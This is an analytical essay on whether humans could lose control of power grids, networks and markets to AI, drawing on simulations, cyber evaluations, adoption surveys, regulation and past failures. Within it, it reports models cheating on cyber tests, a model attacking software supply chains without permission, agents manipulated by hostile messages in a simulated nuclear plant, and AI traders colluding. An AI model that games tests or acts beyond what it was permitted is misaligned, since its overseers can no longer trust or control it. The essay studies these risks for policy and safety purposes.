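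The 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". Their case that humans can stay in control therefore now depends more on what governments do with the time they have.

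### Words and actions in late 2026

By early December 2026, alarm about AI had reached top leaders in business and politics, but it had not yet redirected AI in the way Jedlička's social singularity requires.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would put a human pause into the loop that worries Narayanan. But the law is still a proposal, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would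 shape the rules to suit themselves. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), suspects that the argument over pacing AI to prevent runaway self-improvement is the wrong one to be having.

Britain, too, has only made a statement so far. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the negotiations might delay binding rules at home.

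Voters did act in the US midterm elections, giving the Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that the issue of AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Candidates talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. But voters were reacting to harms they could already see, and the decay of a manual fallback is harder to notice.

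The Pentagon has acted too, though not to slow AI down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a court in California found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

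The binding ruling fits the critics' view that states will resist AI companies that try to overrule them. But the dispute was about which people should control the AI. The government used its power to resist limits on the military's use of AI, and freedom from those limits would also let it hand more decisions to machines.

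## Experiments with AI in simulated grids, markets and industrial networks

An AI could take over a power grid only if it was able to run one, even if owners, voters and governments did not resist. Researchers study this in simulations because experimenting on a real grid would be too risky. Some test whether AI can break a system, and others test whether it can keep one working. To hold power over people for long, an AI would have to keep the electricity on for months or years while they tried to regain control of the grid.

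### Keeping a simulated grid running

The best-known tests of grid control are a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French grid operator RTE and its partners have organised since 2019. Contestants write a program that controls a simulated transmission grid. Every five simulated minutes, the program receives the power flow on every line and can reroute power at a substation or change the output of power stations. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

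*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition in which programs ran a simulated power grid. It had 24 test weeks, two for each month of the year, and a week ended early if any customers lost their supply. In one track, a simulated opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, programs had to handle an unfamiliar mix of renewable and conventional power. For each week, a program scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, 80 if it got through the week, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, which had no background in power systems, won both tracks with average scores of 59 and 51. No team earned any of the points for cutting costs, and every program failed in nine of the 24 weeks in the first track, mostly winter weeks when demand was high.

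Programs now complete most test weeks, though rule changes make the scores hard to compare. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that completed 189 of 208 test weeks in the latest competition. The simulated grid had 186 lines and 62 generators. In 764 practice runs, the program completed 706 weeks, while a program that did nothing completed 152.

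This program uses standard optimisation methods to find promising actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and picks the best. The simulation matters a great deal. One of the program's optimisation tools, used by itself, completed only 70 of the 764 weeks, fewer than doing nothing. The program isn't superintelligent and doesn't use machine learning, which the team tried adding at three points with no detectable benefit. So, at least in this simulator, running a grid minute to minute doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and a superintelligence could presumably do it too. The program made 99 percent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds and had five minutes for each, so a grid company could have had a person check them.

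Part of the program's success comes from a quirk of the simulator, which cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines open to attack there is already out of service. The program therefore tries to keep one such line switched off in each of the three regions. When the team disabled this tactic, attacks across the 764 runs rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed weeks fell to 679. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose another line might take advantage of the one that is switched off.

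AI has kept a much smaller grid running for longer. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, a method Google DeepMind developed for board games that looks several moves ahead. Their best version kept the grid running for an average of 27.6 of a possible 28 days, compared with about three days for a program that did nothing. The grid had only 14 substations and 20 lines, while a real transmission network has thousands of connection points.

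These simulators leave out much of what makes a grid hard to run. They calculate steady flows every five minutes, so a collapse as fast as the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025 would be over within a single step. In the 2026 contest, the lines that the opponent cuts become available again after about two hours on average, without a repair crew. Nobody has to deliver fuel, and the readings are always accurate. A blackout ends the run, so the program never has to restart the grid. The organisers, Marot and colleagues, wanted to develop assistants for operators "rather than a fully autonomous system".

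### Language models in the control room

RAND's definition of loss of control concerns general-purpose AI, so it wouldn't cover the contest programs, which can do only one job. Agents built on language models are closer to the kind of AI the argument is about. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a test in which six models tried to fix problems in simulated networks through actions such as operating switches and adding batteries. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every case, but the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano solved few.

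AI agents can perform well on average and still miss the most serious problems. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four agents performed well on three planning tasks. But one agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found none of the equipment failures that would leave the grid with no workable way to meet demand, which often means a possible blackout. An engineer relying on its report would have had no warning of these failures.

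One remedy is to check the physics independently. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent looks for pairs of simultaneous failures that would overload a grid, and a hidden program recalculates the results instead of relying on the agent's report. A grid company could use a similar check on an AI that reports on its own work.

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents act as the operating team in a simulated nuclear control room and sent them hostile messages from outsiders and impostors. When they replayed the same 149 attacks against four leading models, the plant lost one of six essential safety functions in 8.7 to 12.1 percent of attacks, depending on the model. The same extra safeguards protected some models but made others more vulnerable.

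These rates don't measure the odds of a real accident, because the plant is an abstract simulation made of text, each attack has at most ten messages, and a simple program stands in for the human who approves important actions. Real reactors also have automatic protection that can shut them down whatever the operators decide. But the attackers could not adapt to each AI model, and attackers who could might succeed more often.

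About a third of the attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Christiano's argument depends on many AI systems failing together, and these four mostly failed at different times. Using different models across its power stations would therefore give a country some protection that using the same model everywhere would not. The results also offer some hope of regaining control. If outsiders can push an AI operating team into serious mistakes, a team that had seized a plant might be vulnerable too, although a superintelligence would presumably be much harder to fool.

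### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

The market experiments mostly test whether AI systems coordinate without anyone telling them to. Karnofsky assumed such coordination for the sake of argument, on a far larger scale.

The finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how to trade on it. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the traders reacted too weakly to their information and so made more money than competition would have allowed, without any agreement, communication or intention to collude.

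An example with invented figures shows why it pays traders to hold back. Two traders know that a share priced at 100 is really worth 110. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares and makes about 11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises less and each makes 12,500. A trader who cheated by buying 3,750 would make about 14,100 that day, but if the other responded by competing from then on, both would go back to 11,100. Cheating would therefore bring in about 1,600 extra once and cost about 1,400 every day afterwards. Everyone else in the market loses when the two hold back, because the price stops at 105 instead of nearly 107 and so reflects the share's worth less accurately.

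Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that threats of this kind sustain collusion only if prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large. Collusion can also arise without any threat, when all the traders have the same learning bias and so trade too cautiously. This "artificial stupidity" persists even in efficient markets. A regulator looking for secret messages between the traders would find none in either case.

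Collusion doesn't always hold. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied two algorithms that sold competing products and could see only market prices and their own profits. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds of pricing, but only 36 percent of the simulations produced punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In an electricity market that set prices every five minutes, 50,000 rounds would take about six months, compared with 14 hours at one round a second.

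Simulated market makers have shown similar behaviour. Market makers are firms that stand ready to buy and sell, and they earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites an experiment by Cont and Xiong in which competing AI market makers learned to keep that gap wider than competition would allow.

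All these markets are much simpler than real ones. Frick's has two identical sellers, unchanging costs and perfectly regular customers. The experiments also test how traders settle down in ordinary conditions, so they reveal little about what AI traders would do in a panic. The main reason for concern about a panic is theoretical. Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may all make the same mistake. During a crash, they might all sell at once.

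These results give Karnofsky's assumption a little support, because AI systems learned to cooperate without communicating. But each was pursuing its own profit, and the cooperation lasted only while cheating was unprofitable or the algorithms hadn't learned that it was profitable. This is very different from a joint plan against humans. A trader who makes excess profits also doesn't control the market, since the exchange can still suspend trading. None of these experiments had AI run an exchange, a central counterparty or a payment system.

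### Attacking simulated industrial sites

The evidence that AI can break things is stronger. In an October article for Axios, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Sabin (2026) reports that researchers at the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

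| Models tested by Frenos | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best models | Roughly 90 percent |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2 percent |
| Best American model with downloadable weights | 5.2 percent |

The models didn't carry out any of these plans, and a plan that looks complete may fail against real equipment. The models also started with information that an attacker might need a long time to collect. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't use the results to work out how fast AI is improving. But the researchers used a fairly simple set-up, and Frenos's chief technology officer thinks a better one could have raised the scores.

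The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, tracks the trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It measures how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even that trend. Both were so close to perfect on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

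AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and requires a seven-step attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed it when AISI first tested GPT-5.5 that spring. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks that attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer result for Cooling Tower, and stronger models have come out since.

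The ranges are easier to attack than well-defended sites. The networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. AISI says the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should now include active defenders, because AI may soon solve every test made up of passive, vulnerable machines. AISI is adding such defences. Success on a range also doesn't show how much physical damage an attack would cause, since a real site may have relays and mechanical safety devices that work independently of the software under attack.

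AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Some successes may therefore be due more to flaws in a test than to skill at attacking networks.

Most of these tests measure the AI's ability to attack, not its inclination, because the researchers told it to attack. Some evidence on inclination comes from AISI, which reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

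### Why running a system is harder than breaking it

A success rate that is high enough for an attacker can be too low for a grid operator, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, while an operator has to succeed every week. If attempts are independent, a model that completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten, since the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The grid program by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 91 percent of its test weeks, but if those results are also independent, its chance of getting through ten weeks in a row is just under 40 percent.

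| Attempts, or weeks in charge | Chance that at least one attack has succeeded | Chance that the grid has not yet failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 91 percent |
| 4 | 76 percent | 68 percent |
| 10 | 97 percent | 38 percent |
| 26 | Over 99.9 percent | 8 percent |
| 52 | Over 99.9 percent | 0.7 percent |

To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, the program could afford to fail in only about one week in 500.

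Neither column is a forecast. On a defended network, a failed attack may alert people who then block that route, so the attacker's chances wouldn't keep rising as they do here. The test weeks were also harsher than ordinary ones, because the simulated opponent tried to attack each region about every 32 hours. A real grid can also recover from a blackout, which the contests don't test. Human operators sometimes black out their customers and stay in charge because they can restart the system, so an AI that could do the same wouldn't need a perfect record.

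No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can run infrastructure for months against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The 28 simulated days on the 14-substation grid came closest to testing endurance, but the program had people's full consent. No one in these grid contests cut off the program's data, withheld spare parts or tried to take back the controls. A proper test would include all of these, as well as repairs and a restart after a blackout, on a grid of realistic size.

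Researchers may soon have better equipment for these experiments. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed that puts AI agents into simulated power systems and operational technology and makes a scenario harder until the agent fails. The announcement gives no results, and it mentions attack and defence but not agents running a system for long periods.

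## How much AI runs grids, networks and markets today

As of December 2026, companies have given AI much more authority in finance than in electricity. A four-step scale makes the sectors easier to compare.

| Step | Example from a power grid | What a person must do to stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | AI forecasts tomorrow's demand | Ignore the advice |
| AI acts after approval | AI plans a repair and orders it once an operator agrees | Refuse |
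| AI acts, but a person can intervene | AI charges and discharges a large battery while an operator watches | Notice the mistake and override the AI in time |
| AI acts alone | AI runs the battery with nobody watching | Find out afterwards, then change or disconnect the AI |

Once AI can act without approval, an operator has to step in to stop its mistakes. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of oversight and argues for firm limits on AI autonomy in infrastructure, on the grounds that AI copes badly with crises and cascading failures unlike anything in its training.

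### Electricity

The big grid operators mostly use AI for advice and paperwork. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," wrote PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. PJM uses an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications to connect new power stations. The tool checks, for instance, whether a developer has proved that it controls the site. Duke Energy, a large American utility, also uses AI to speed up parts of the connection process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. Mistakes in this work can be expensive, but engineers have months or years to find them before construction starts.

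In 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, which also oversees grid reliability for much of the western United States, began a pilot with the software company OATI to have language models help with planned maintenance. Every day, power companies send CAISO more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 to take transmission equipment out, and about 3,000 outages are under way at any time. Reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of staff time a day. Khuhro says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the AI agents from the pilot are now in regular use. Each night they review more than 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes, and one agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts. OATI calls some of the agents autonomous, but they only analyse and advise, and human reviewers make the final decisions.

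Khuhro, an executive at OATI, reports how fast the agents work but not how often they miss something. The agents' speed could also weaken human review, even if reviewers kept the same authority. Forty hours spread over 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. If managers cut the total to ten hours because the AI had already checked everything, reviewers would have about 50 seconds per request. They could still reject any request, but they would mostly be reading the AI's summary.

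A few tools go slightly beyond analysis. EPRI (2026), a research institute that works with utilities, has built an assistant that answers operators' questions about alarms, and this year added basic suggestions about what to do. Another of its tools drafts a scope of work and, once an engineer approves it, runs simulations using a group of AI agents that act only on a model of the grid.

AI has more authority over some smaller equipment. *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes early deployments of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. The grid can easily survive the loss of one such farm, but it might have more trouble if hundreds of farms used the same agent, because they could all make the same mistake at once.

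In China, too, AI mostly assists the people who run the grid. State Grid Jiaxing, a power company in Zhejiang province, has a "virtual chief dispatcher" that spots anomalies, makes phone calls and sends out work orders to help human dispatchers. China Daily (2025) reports the company's own figures from a pilot, in which dispatchers found information 30 percent faster and handled critical operations over 40 percent more efficiently. Gao Hongchao, a scientist on a national power project, told Dialogue Earth, an environmental news organisation, that China's grids can't make full use of AI for dispatch, partly because it is legally unclear who is responsible for its errors. Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* reports that Shenzhen nevertheless used AI more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025 to reduce demand at peak hours.

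Grid maintenance is also becoming more automated. State Grid, China's main grid company, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for work that includes inspections, emergency response and repairs on live lines, according to Li in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*.

S&P Global (2026) surveyed staff at utilities and oil and gas companies about their AI projects. About a quarter of the projects funded over the previous year were meant to produce AI that would act without human intervention, and another quarter AI that would act by itself under set conditions. About 27 percent of respondents said AI agents were already fully integrated across their organisation, compared with 18 percent across all industries.

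These figures don't show how much of the grid AI runs. The most common general use was summarising documents, at 78 percent of companies, which gives an AI no control over the electricity supply even if it works unsupervised. The figures also describe what projects aim to do, not what is running now. Only 37 percent of the past year's projects were in successful operation, and companies had already ended 34 percent. If fully autonomous projects succeeded as often as the rest, about 9 percent of all projects would be both fully autonomous and working.

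The consultancy Deloitte found that 35 to 52 percent of the American utilities it surveyed had deployed AI for various kinds of infrastructure maintenance, and 32 to 37 percent for planning and design. The survey covered executives at 60 investor-owned companies, according to the magazine T&D World. It measured how many utilities use AI for each task, not how much authority the AI has.

On 17 September, New York's utility regulator gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, including AI that only makes recommendations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the regulator is worried about growing dependence on systems that can hallucinate, suffer cyberattacks or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Companies will then have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their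 AI use* (2026). Over time, these reports could show whether AI moves from making recommendations to taking actions.

### Communications

Telephone companies are trying to build networks that run themselves. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network manages itself in all circumstances. At level 3, software can detect and correct some problems without human approval. At level 4, it also predicts problems and acts across several parts of the network. Both levels correspond roughly to AI that acts while a person can still intervene. China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by number of customers, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025.

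A level usually applies to a particular job, and operators often assess themselves. A company might therefore reach level 4 at saving energy in its mobile masts while engineers still configure its core routers by hand. The damage an AI could do depends heavily on which job it has. In the 2022 Rogers outage, one deleted routing filter brought down a national network. An AI with permission to change routing could cause that kind of failure, while one that could only switch masts to low power at night could not.

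Communications companies, banks and utilities also increasingly share the same suppliers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of what British customers spent on cloud services. An operator that switches AI models may still run the new one in the same company's data centres.

### Finance

Trading firms stopped approving each order long ago. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority estimated that high-frequency trading made up 24 percent of the value of share trading in the EU counting only specialist firms, or 43 percent counting all traders with very short-lived orders. Most of these programs followed fixed rules and were nothing like general-purpose AI, but that may be changing. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI featured in 19 percent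 of patent applications for algorithmic trading in 2017, and in more than half every year since 2020. Patents are a poor measure of what firms use, though, because many inventions are never put into practice.

The best evidence on autonomy comes from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Three-quarters of the firms surveyed used AI, and a third used it to detect fraud. About 55 percent of the uses involved at least some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent involved fully autonomous decisions. An AI that blocks a suspicious card payment usually acts before anyone has looked at the payment, but the bank loses little control because the customer can ring to have it approved. Credit decisions are slower and easier to review. No central bank appears to have let AI decide which transfers a large settlement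 system carries out.

Only 34 percent of the firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 percent said they partially understood it. A third of all uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 percent two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers the firms named, and three accounted for 44 percent of the model providers, though the two groups may overlap.

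The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, warned in November 2024 that firms using similar AI models and data might all trade the same way and make a crash worse. It also warned about reliance on a few suppliers. A year later it reported that regulators were still at an early stage in monitoring either problem and lacked comparable data, so the likelihood of many firms failing together is still unknown.

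### Who could take control back

Surveys of AI adoption don't show how easily a utility could stop using AI. Suppose two utilities use AI to advise on dispatch. One switches it off for a day every month and has its operators do the work, while the other has let its forecasters go and cancelled the licence for its old software. Both would give the same survey answer, but only the first could switch its AI off tomorrow without much trouble. Adoption figures also don't show whether the utility or its supplier holds the passwords, or whether anyone has practised a shutdown.

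A company may not know how much AI it would have to remove. In the S&P Global survey, 46 percent of companies had acquired AI as an upgrade to software they already used, and 45 percent had bought it inside hardware. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's actions afterwards, or the information and reasons behind them.

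The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a year-long study of these problems by Pendleton and colleagues on 3 December. They argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that it is being adopted faster than safeguards are being developed. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time, because a faulty AI at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, while one that controls a utility might cut off the power or water. This comparison understates the risk in finance a little, because a fault in a widely used model could affect many banks at once.

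Their most important warning is that AI will gradually replace workers, "leaving fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". This is a forecast, and people still make the decisions at PJM and CAISO. But the four-step scale doesn't account for the risk in this warning. An AI that only gives advice can still be hard to remove if the people who used to work without it have left.

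Pendleton and colleagues propose that companies and every branch of US federal and state government apply established methods for managing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure. They want this done now, because changing course will become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into critical systems. They also think the current AI boom gives companies enough reason to pay for the extra resilience.

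In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says companies are moving AI into the control loop, where it directly affects physical equipment, while boards and investors press them to hurry. He is concerned because many already monitor their industrial systems so poorly that after a failure they cannot tell whether the cause was an attack, a fault or a mistake. AI that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause to rule out.

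Dragos found that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring, which Dragos sells, detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring probably explains only part of this gap, since companies that pay for it are likely to have better security in general. Still, people who can't tell what an AI has done will have trouble deciding whether to stop it.

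Robert Lee also asks what would happen if an AI supplier went bankrupt and its product vanished overnight. A company that could carry on by hand or with older systems would be prepared for that and for a government order to switch the AI off. Lee advises companies to list everything that depends on AI and to keep the ability to work without it.

### What happens to people's skills

People can keep their jobs and still lose the ability to do them without help. The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. It compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors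 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this 6-point drop (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), but the study did not assign patients at random to the two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed.

Pilots are a closer parallel to grid operators, because both spend much of their time supervising automatic controls. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand flying was still mostly good, although they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

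Research on unused skills in general fits this pattern. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined earlier studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was doing worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

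A grid operator's work is mostly mental, so these results are a bad sign for control rooms. Operators taking over from a failed AI would have to work out the state of the grid and then choose what to do, which is roughly what the pilots found hard. But grid operators work in teams and train on simulators, and most still make the decisions themselves. No published study appears to have measured operators' skills before and after a control room adopted AI, so the size of the loss there is unknown, and the 6 points from the Polish clinics are not an estimate of it.

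Skills may start to suffer while AI is still only advising. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments on people working with automation. With more automation, people performed better while it worked but worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. EPRI's alarm assistant took a small step in that direction when it began suggesting actions to operators. AI might also help people learn. EPRI offers a setting for novices that explains alarms at greater length, and PJM sees operator training as one use for AI.

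### What the law requires

The European Union has the most explicit legal duty of human oversight. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them safely. Companies that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Grid companies keep control systems for many years, so some AI could remain exempt for a long time.

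The definition of a safety component may leave an even bigger gap. In the Act's introductory text, these components protect infrastructure or people but are not "necessary in order for the system to function", such as a fire alarm in a data centre. An AI that a grid could not operate without might therefore fall outside the category, although it would be the hardest kind to switch off.

The Act also classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Separate EU rules cover trading programs and require investment firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Firms can use this off switch with fairly little disruption, because halting their trading doesn't cut off a city's electricity.

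The United States and its allies have so far relied on voluntary guidance for AI in operational technology. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies recommend keeping people involved in important decisions and ensuring that equipment fails safely if the AI fails. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills needed in an outage, and say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and argues that keeping industrial systems running through an attack should be a central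 aim of American AI security policy.

NERC's binding reliability standards, which weren't written with AI in mind, require North American grid operators to have certified people in the positions that control the grid in real time. If a control centre stops working, a backup must be able to take over within two hours, and staff must test the backup every year for at least two hours. They must also train to restart the grid after a blackout. European grid operators must also keep a separate backup control room.

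These rules preserve much of what people would need to take back control, including trained staff, a second building and a plan for restarting the grid. But a backup centre can run the same AI as the main one, and an operator could pass the annual test without switching it off. As Perez found, laws on AI don't require operators to manage without it either. NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association, but it isn't binding. A small addition to the annual test, requiring staff to run the backup centre with every AI tool off, would at least show which operators could still do so.

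## What real failures, attacks and runaway agents have shown

People have had to regain control of markets, computers and power grids from faulty software, hackers and, in 2026, AI agents. These cases test parts of the argument that humans could lose control to a superintelligent AI, such as how fast a failure spreads, whether anyone notices and what recovery takes. Nobody has yet had to take a power grid back from an AI, and no AI in these cases ran infrastructure that the public depended on.

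### Trading programs that moved faster than their owners

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as other traders bought and sold more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points within 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

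An automatic safeguard ended the fall in futures prices by pausing trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter and cancel orders. Prices then steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the selling began, most prices were close to normal.

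The crash supports the worry about decisions too fast for human review, since nobody could have understood it in 13 minutes. It also shows that people can limit a fast system in advance, because the exchange had already set the trigger for the pause and the selling program could not change it. Regulators soon extended the idea to individual shares, halting trading for five minutes in any that moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.

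No program had to malfunction to cause the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. But they and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000.

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the brokerage Knight Capital malfunctioned, and the people in charge had 45 minutes to stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, the SEC, reports that a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that turned on the new software also turned on the old code on the eighth server. Because of a change made in 2005, the old code no longer detected when a customer's order had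 been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It made 4 million trades from 212 small orders and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of shares it had bought or sold by mistake. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After it opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. Their monitoring tool didn't display that limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set the old code running there too.

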